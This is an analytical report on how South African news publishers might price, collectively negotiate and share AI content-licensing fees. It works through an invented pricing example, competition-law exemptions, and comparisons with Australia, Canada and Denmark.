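Some publishers are still getting deals. In November, Anthropic paid a news publisher, the Associated Press, for the first time, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement. Digiday's *Media Briefing* also found that AI licensing was becoming a meaningful source of growth in publishers' results for the first quarter of 2026. But the Associated Press, an international news agency, and Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and the New Yorker, are the kinds of publisher that Purcell says get deals.

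### Pricing the invented month

The invented South African news site had 720,000 verified article fetches in a month, and users triggered 200,000 of them. The example assumes that the site charges R20 per 1,000 fetches, earns R150 in advertising per 1,000 visits, and loses one visit for every ten user-triggered fetches.

| Basis | Calculation | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---:|
| All article fetches | 720,000 at R20 per 1,000 | R14,400 |
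| User-triggered fetches only | 200,000 at R20 per 1,000 | R4,000 |
| Lost visits | 20,000 at R150 per 1,000 | R3,000 |

At the November 2025 exchange rate, R20 was about $1.16, slightly above the prices of Cloudflare and Exa. The highest of the three fees comes to R172,800 a year, well under half the average grant of about R465,000 that small publishers' projects had received from the Google-financed fund.

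The next table changes one assumption at a time. The prices per fetch run from Cloudflare's minimum to Bright Data's list price, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Assumption changed | Range | Monthly fee |
|---|---|---:|
| Price per 1,000 fetches | R17 to R43 | R12,240 to R30,960 |
| Share of the 720,000 fetches that companies pay for | 1% to 100% | R144 to R14,400 |
| Share of user-triggered fetches that replace a visit | 1% to 50% | R300 to R15,000 |
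| Advertising income per 1,000 visits | R75 to R300 | R1,500 to R6,000 |

The result depends most on the share of fetches that companies pay for, which can change it by a factor of 100. The site would earn R14,400 if every crawler paid, but no published evidence supports that assumption. If 12% of the fetches reached a paywall, as in TollBit's figures, and companies paid for all of those, the site would earn about R1,700. A publisher would therefore gain more from finding one reliable buyer than from doubling its price.

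The least certain number in estimating lost visits is the share of fetches that replace a visit. A fee of R20 per 1,000 user-triggered fetches covers the lost advertising only if fewer than about 13% of them replace a visit. The limit would be lower for a publisher that sells subscriptions, because a lost visit can also mean a lost subscriber.

These sums leave out Google's AI Overviews, because the count of fetches excludes Googlebot. Suppose the site used to get two million visits a month from Google Search and lost 10% of them, in line with the rough estimate for AI Overviews. The 200,000 lost visits would be worth R30,000, more than twice the fee for all the crawlers' fetches. For a site that depends on search, a deal with Google could matter more than the deals with every other AI company combined.

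### What raises or lowers the price

Panigrahi told Tobitt that unique content, a paywall, a strong brand and freshness let a publisher charge more. He said local news commands a premium because it is hard to replace. This should help a paper that is the only one reporting on a town's council and courts, although a high price per article brings in little money if few people ask about that town.

News loses value quickly because a competitor can report the same facts in its own words within hours. ClaudeBot's quick visits to Newswire's new articles suggest that at least one large company wants news early. A publisher could charge for access to an article for the first day or two, then let crawlers use it for search but still not for training.

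Archives are worth less than many publishers hope. Purcell believes that AI companies have already taken everything on the open web. The exceptions are articles that were always behind a strict paywall and old newspapers that nobody has digitised. Before selling them, a publisher would have to check that it owns the rights, which may be difficult for work by journalists who left decades ago.

Models learn a language from text, and far less text exists online in isiXhosa than in English. A large, well-edited isiXhosa archive could therefore be valuable to an AI company that wants to serve isiXhosa speakers. But the company might decide that those users bring in too little revenue, or make do with translated text. No published deal shows that AI companies pay extra for African-language journalism. A publisher could test the demand by offering its isiXhosa archive separately.

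The price falls when a buyer has alternatives. Agency copy, for example, adds almost no value to a licence. Panigrahi gave the example of a publisher that writes 40 articles a day about Donald Trump. A bot may need only four or five reports on a story, so one more version adds little.

Scraping lowers the price of even exclusive work. According to Pachal, the Financial Times found a trial account that had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, using 700,000 IP addresses. People Inc., which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, blocks all but 38 of the tens of thousands of bots that try to scrape its sites each day.

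#### Publishing a rate

A publisher can set a rate even if nobody pays it. Jacob Salamon of Trusted Media Brands, an American publisher, told Digiday that established rates would give his company more grounds for a claim after a major settlement or court decision. In South Africa, a publisher could cite its rate when claiming a reasonable royalty for infringement. A court would probably give little weight to a rate such as the £500 per article that Ponsford found in British website terms unless somebody had paid it.

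Real sales can also work against a publisher. If it accepts R20 per 1,000 fetches from one company, the next company can cite that as the market price, and so can a defendant in court. Several larger publishers have refused to join Google's pilot, hoping for a better offer. A small publisher that needs the money may reasonably accept, but the contract should state that the price covers only a named use for a limited time and excludes past and future training.

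## Negotiating as a group

An AI company loses very little by turning down one South African publisher, because other publishers report much of the same news. The publisher also has to recover the cost of negotiating. The invented site in the pricing example would earn at most R172,800 a year from all crawler fees. If lawyers and technical staff cost R200,000 per contract, a contract would lose money in its first year even if it brought in all those fees.

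AI companies have similar costs. At R200,000 each, contracts with 200 publishers would cost a company R40 million, which may be far more than it expects to gain from South African news. Madhav Chinnappa, a consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a few more. If OpenAI did the same in South Africa, Media24 would be the most likely to get a deal, and a community paper would almost certainly not get one.

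In a passage Bird quotes about the small size of South African media, the Inquiry suggested that "collective selling may solve this issue". A group could offer most of the country's news in one contract. It would also have more leverage, because an AI company would find it harder to replace every local source than to replace one newspaper's report on a town council. But a group cannot create demand among companies that have shown little interest in South African deals.

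Negotiating as a group also makes it harder for platforms to divide publishers with private offers. The Press Council of South Africa's *Competition Commission findings exciting, proactive* describes an apparent "divide and conquer" approach before the Inquiry, in which platforms offered certain publishers deals on confidential terms. The largest publishers have the most reason to accept such offers, and a group that loses them has much less to sell.

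### Why publishers need an exemption

Section 4 of the Competition Act forbids competitors to fix a price or any other trading condition. They cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it does more good than harm, and a first offence can cost a company up to 10% of its annual turnover. Two newspapers that agreed to charge OpenAI R20 per 1,000 fetches would therefore risk a large fine. An agreement to block GPTBot until OpenAI paid could also break the law, although each publisher is free to block it on its own.

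The large groups have reason to take collusion concerns seriously. The Commission once investigated Caxton, Media24, Independent Newspapers and Avusa, a forerunner of Arena, for possible collusion, according to PYMNTS, though the investigation was unrelated to AI.

AI companies could reasonably object to a joint price. A group that controlled nearly all South African news could charge more than its members' articles are worth, because a buyer would have no other supplier. An exemption could reduce this danger by letting members also sell separately, but that would make it easier for a company to buy only from the largest members.

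#### Two ways to get one

The Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition can issue a block exemption, which permits a whole category of agreements. To do so, the Minister must consult the Commission and then make regulations under sections 10(10) and 78(1) of the Act, as in the South African government's *Block Exemption for the Promotion of Exports, 2025* (2025).

That exemption shows how quickly the process can move. The Minister published a draft for comment on 12 August 2025, after the United States imposed 30% tariffs on South African goods. According to Mondaq, the draft exemption applied to several bans, including those on fixing prices and dividing markets. Acts Online's *Competition Act* (2025) reports that the final version took effect that December and lasts five years.

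A company or an association can apply to the Commission for its own exemption, so publishers don't have to wait for the Minister. The Commission may grant one if the agreement serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as helping small businesses compete or stopping an industry's decline, and news publishers could argue that theirs serves either purpose.

The South African Society of Physiotherapy applied in July 2024 for permission to negotiate fees collectively with medical schemes and hospitals, and the Commission granted its members an exemption from the Competition Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *South African Society of Physiotherapy awarded exemption to Competition Act*. Physiotherapists are in a similar position to small publishers because many small practices deal with a few large buyers.

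#### What has happened for news publishers

In November 2025, the Inquiry recommended a block exemption for the media. Bizcommunity reported that it would cover AI content licensing, the terms on which platforms let publishers earn money, advertising technology prices, and joint advertising sales by community media. SANEF supported it as "essential legal cover", The African Mirror reported.

The Inquiry only recommended the exemption, which would permit publishers to bargain together but would not oblige any company to negotiate with them. Some accounts overstate this. The Press Council's article describes media organisations as having an exemption, and Bird describes the Inquiry's overall solution as requiring large technology companies to negotiate collectively. Markovitz calls the recommendation a real win but notes that it leaves the imbalance of power unchanged.

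A legal analysis published by Polity (2026) on 31 March still described the exemption as a recommendation. By early December, nearly 13 months after the final report, neither a draft exemption nor an application by news publishers had become public. The export exemption went from draft to law in four months, so the delay is probably due more to priorities than to procedure.

### Who could negotiate

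| Body | Whom it represents | What it had done by early December 2026 | Difficulty as a negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANEF | Editors and senior journalists | Asked the Inquiry for fair compensation, backed the exemption and objected to Meta's terms | Its members do not own the articles |
| Association of Independent Publishers | Small, local and independent publishers | Joined SANEF's submission to the Inquiry and set up a fund with Google | It runs a fund that Google pays for |
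| Publisher Support Services | Media24, Arena, Caxton, Independent Media and the Mail & Guardian, its founders | Announced a joint case against Google and Meta in 2021 | Small publishers may not trust it to divide the money |
| A licensing body | Any publisher that joins | None was known to be selling AI licences for South African news | It would need rights from each publisher |

Publisher Support Services is the closest thing the owners have to a negotiating body. Its chair, Hoosain Karjieker, said in 2021 that the publishers wanted to emulate countries that had forced platforms to negotiate, and he invited other media houses to join, TechCentral reported. Publisher Support Services made its case to the Commission, and competitors can generally make such a case together without an exemption. It does not appear to have opened talks with any AI company.

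The Association of Independent Publishers knows the small titles best, but some small publishers might not accept it as a negotiator. In July 2026 its board answered a memorandum of grievances from small publishers' organisations and individuals (Shoatja, 2026, *AIP Board Responds to Memorandum*).

A licensing body could include both large and small publishers. One possible model is the collective AI licence that the non-profit Publishers' Licensing Services launched in Britain in March. AI companies will pay to use a shared store of content for training and for grounding answers, and publishers of any size can take part, according to *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026).

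The RSL collective also wants to work with national bodies, so that each can license the work of the other's members. A South African body could use such an arrangement to reach foreign buyers, but it would first have to settle whether publishers or their journalists own the AI rights to each article.

#### The call for a common response

Speakers at the launch of *The Protocol Gap: South Africa* in September 2026 repeatedly called for solidarity, partly because small sites are less able than large ones to refuse crawlers. Irene Jay Liu of the International Fund for Public Interest Media urged publishers to look beyond their own circumstances and "decide collectively as an industry to advocate for specific remedies", Davis reported.

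Liu called for joint advocacy, which publishers can begin without an exemption. They could jointly ask the Minister for the block exemption, or Parliament to address AI training in the Copyright Amendment Bill. They would need the exemption before agreeing on a price. No joint negotiating position had emerged from the launch by early December.

### What foreign models have produced

#### Australia

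Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 gave the government power to force a platform to bargain with publishers. If talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. The government never applied the code to any company, but the threat led Google and Meta to sign deals commonly estimated at about A$200 million a year. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals.

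A company could avoid the code if it stopped carrying news, so in August 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a levy of 2.5% on the local advertising revenue of Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn. The levy applies whether or not they carry news, unless they strike deals with eight news businesses (Stan, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, 2026). Spending on deals counts against the levy, which gives a platform a reason to negotiate (AdNews, *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament*, 2026).

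A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe A$25 million if it signed no deals. A companion law, the News Journalism Payments Bill, distributes the levy money to news organisations. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 13 August and reached the Senate a week later, according to OPAX's *News Journalism Payments Bill 2026* (2026).

The levy does not cover AI platforms, as AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026) points out. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore ignore it. Google has to pay or sign deals because of its advertising business, regardless of how much news its AI features use.

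#### Canada

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires large search and social media companies that make news available to bargain with news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from individual bargaining. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead.

Meta's refusal may yet succeed. The Canadian government was reportedly close to exempting Meta before trade talks collapsed in August, and on 2 December 2026 Unifor, a union that represents many Canadian media workers, wrote to the responsible minister about those reports. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026) argues that any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year would be a step backwards. The union also says that 142 local news outlets closed in Canada over five years. Google's money did not stop the closures, but the figure does not show whether the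 Act slowed them or made them worse.

#### Denmark

Danish publishers chose to negotiate together. Their collective, DPCMO, dates from 2021 and represents almost the entire industry, including the public broadcaster. Danish publishers have a stronger legal position than South African ones because EU law gives them a specific right over the online use of their publications.

DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts they show in results, although it and Google still disagree about what the content is worth. It also has a deal with ProRata, a small AI company, for a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content. But it has no deal with most of the major generative AI companies, and no Danish news organisation has signed one with OpenAI.

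DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, the maker of Gemini, did not dispute having trained on Danish articles but would not pay. Mediation and arbitration were voluntary, and many companies declined them. In February 2026 DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn. It alleges that OpenAI trained on its members' work until at least summer 2024 and gave them no way to opt out until at least summer 2023.

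| Model | Result for publishers | Result for AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's 2021 code | Deals estimated at A$200 million a year, some of which Meta let lapse | Outside the code |
| Australia's 2026 levy | No payments reported by early December | AI platforms not covered |
| Canada's Online News Act | C$100 million a year from Google and no news on Meta's services | No separate AI payment |
| Denmark's collective | Interim licences for search extracts | A deal with ProRata, none with OpenAI, and a lawsuit |

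Publishers got large sums where governments could impose something worse on the companies than a deal. Denmark's experience suggests that negotiating as a group may not be enough to make the biggest AI companies pay, even when nearly every publisher takes part. A South African exemption would let publishers negotiate together, as Danish publishers already could, but without the EU right that the Danes also had. It could still help them sell to smaller AI companies and share the cost of a lawsuit.

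### If companies drop South African news

An AI company that faces a joint price can stop using South African news, much as Meta stopped carrying news in Canada. If a chatbot company did this now, publishers would lose few readers. Chatbots appear to send them roughly one visit for every hundred from Google, based on the Commission's count of chatbot referrals and Google's count of its own clicks, although the two counts cover different years and probably different sites.

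Losing Google would be a disaster for many publishers, far worse than the inconvenience of losing ChatGPT. Google would lose something too, since news made up 5% to 10% of its searches by the Inquiry's estimate. Publishers could lower the risk by negotiating over AI features separately from ordinary search and getting a written promise that Google will not demote publishers that refuse its terms.

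The public could lose more than the publishers would. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cholera outbreak in Hammanskraal might get an answer based on a foreign summary or an unreliable local page. The AI company might also continue to use South African reporting indirectly. Unifor notes that news still reaches Meta's services in Canada, and an AI company could similarly get a local investigation from a foreign newspaper that had rewritten it.

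A group could make withdrawal less likely by starting with a modest fee for a one-year trial and by offering material the company cannot get elsewhere, such as African-language archives. The company might still withdraw, because only a payment it owes whether or not it uses news, like Australia's levy, removes the financial reason to do so.

### Dividing a joint payment

Members of a group also have to agree on how to share the money. Suppose an AI company pays R10 million a year to three invented outlets:

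| Outlet | Yearly fetches | Monthly visits | Journalists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| National site in English | 850,000 | 9,000,000 | 80 |
| Regional site in English | 130,000 | 900,000 | 15 |
| Weekly in isiXhosa | 20,000 | 100,000 | 5 |

Each rule gives them different shares:

| Rule | National site | Regional site | isiXhosa weekly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fetches | R8.5 million | R1.3 million | R200,000 |
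| Audience | R9 million | R900,000 | R100,000 |
| Journalists employed | R8 million | R1.5 million | R500,000 |
| Journalists, with those working in African languages counted twice | R7.62 million | R1.43 million | R950,000 |

Under the last rule, the isiXhosa weekly gets more than nine times as much as it would if the money were split by audience, and the national site gets about 15% less. A large publisher might accept that loss to keep the group together. But the national site would lose far more if the group included a hundred small weeklies instead of one.

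Dividing the fees by how often crawlers fetch each member's pages is the easiest rule to check, but it would pay nothing to a member that blocks crawlers. This would reward publishers for allowing crawlers and so weaken the group's main threat, which is to block them. The rule also favours sites with large archives that bots visit repeatedly.

Measuring by audience size favours the big national brands, whose readers are easier to count. A site can also increase its audience with celebrity gossip that costs little to produce.

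Paying publishers by the number of journalists they employ rewards reporting. It favours labour-intensive newsrooms over those that use AI to publish more with fewer people, and it requires a definition of "journalist" strict enough to stop publishers from counting marketing staff. A language bonus could encourage publishers to run English articles through translation software, so it should apply only to original reporting.

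ProRata uses another rule for its own search tool. It estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and divides half of the advertising revenue among them in proportion. This ties payment to use, but a group of publishers could apply the rule only if the AI company shared its records.

Australia's recent negotiations show how much these details matter. The government cut the maximum share of a platform's levy payment that one outlet could receive from 25% to 17%, then restored it after Nine and News Corp objected that the change undervalued the businesses employing the most journalists. On a levy payment of A$25 million, the higher cap lets one outlet receive up to A$2 million more. The government also doubled an extra weighting, to 20%, for regional journalists, smaller publishers and media serving underrepresented communities. Publishers with revenue below A$150,000 a year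 can apply for separate grants.

A similar mixture would suit South Africa. Payment would depend mainly on how many journalists each member employs, with a bonus for African-language reporting and a minimum for the smallest members. Without the minimum, a paper with two reporters would receive too little to cover the cost of the paperwork.

#### The Digital News Transformation Fund

South Africa already has some experience of distributing a technology company's money through the Digital News Transformation Fund. Google's R114 million for the fund pays for projects that help small, local and independent publishers strengthen their digital operations, reach more readers and become more sustainable. Recipients must belong to the Press Council, a condition Google accepted, according to TechCentral.

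The fund chooses among applications instead of using a formula. This lets it support a good idea from a tiny paper, but it also favours publishers that can write a good application. The fund is also slow. The association and its partners spent more than a year arranging it before the launch in November 2024, and most of the money had not reached publishers by June 2026. A third round of funding was due to open on 3 August.

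Dividing the money equally would have been faster but would have left each recipient with little. Split among the 263 news sites in *The Protocol Gap: South Africa*, the yearly R38 million would have come to about R144,000 each, less than a third of the fund's average grant. That might pay part of one reporter's salary but would not rebuild a website.

The fund's rules would need changes to work for a joint AI licence. The fund excludes the large groups, whose articles an AI company would probably want most. It also restricts how recipients spend the money, whereas a publisher that had sold a licence would expect to spend the fee as it liked. The fund is more useful as evidence that large and small publishers can accept membership of an independent complaints body as a test of who qualifies.

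### Public funding or a levy instead

A levy or public funding would spare publishers from having to prove that an AI company used their articles or infringed copyright. It would also provide money to papers whose work AI companies do not want. The usual argument for such support is that journalism is a public good, because people who never buy a newspaper still benefit when its reporters expose a corrupt tender. Daily Maverick's *We can save journalism in South Africa* gives the example of reporting on state capture, the takeover of public institutions for private gain. The reporting contributed to the recovery of billions of rand, but the publishers that paid for it got almost none of the benefit. Daily Maverick was one of those publishers and would gain from public support.

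The Commission's provisional levy of 5% to 10% would have been much higher than Australia's. A company with R1 billion in South African revenue would have owed R50 million to R100 million, compared with R25 million at Australia's rate if all its revenue came from advertising. According to the Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond compensation*, the Commission considered the difficulties other countries had with bargaining laws when it drew up its provisional remedies.

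A levy on AI companies alone might raise little at first, because their South African income is probably small compared with Google's advertising sales. It would have to cover subscriptions, which Australia's advertising levy does not, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs. Google objected that the provisional measures would force it to subsidise certain publishers.

Public funding avoids the trade dispute but makes taxpayers pay for a loss that AI companies may have caused. The Government Communication and Information System, the state's communications department, has developed 19 recommendations with the industry. They include tax incentives for readers and advertisers, development finance for publishers, and mobile access to news without data charges. Daily Maverick considers the recommendations sound but doubts that the government will carry them out.

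Canada subsidises journalists' pay through a tax credit, which its 2026 budget expanded. In South Africa, such a credit would help a loss-making newspaper only if the state paid out any part of the credit that exceeded the paper's tax bill.

Government money can also threaten editorial independence, since a minister who dislikes a newspaper's coverage may try to cut its funding. A formula fixed in law leaves less room for this than yearly grants do. SANEF has proposed a separate Journalism Fund SA, jointly run by several kinds of stakeholder. South Africa also has a statutory body, the Media Development and Diversity Agency, that supports small and community media. Either could distribute a levy without having to work out which articles an AI company had used, but publishers would still need a licence agreement to control how AI companies use their work.
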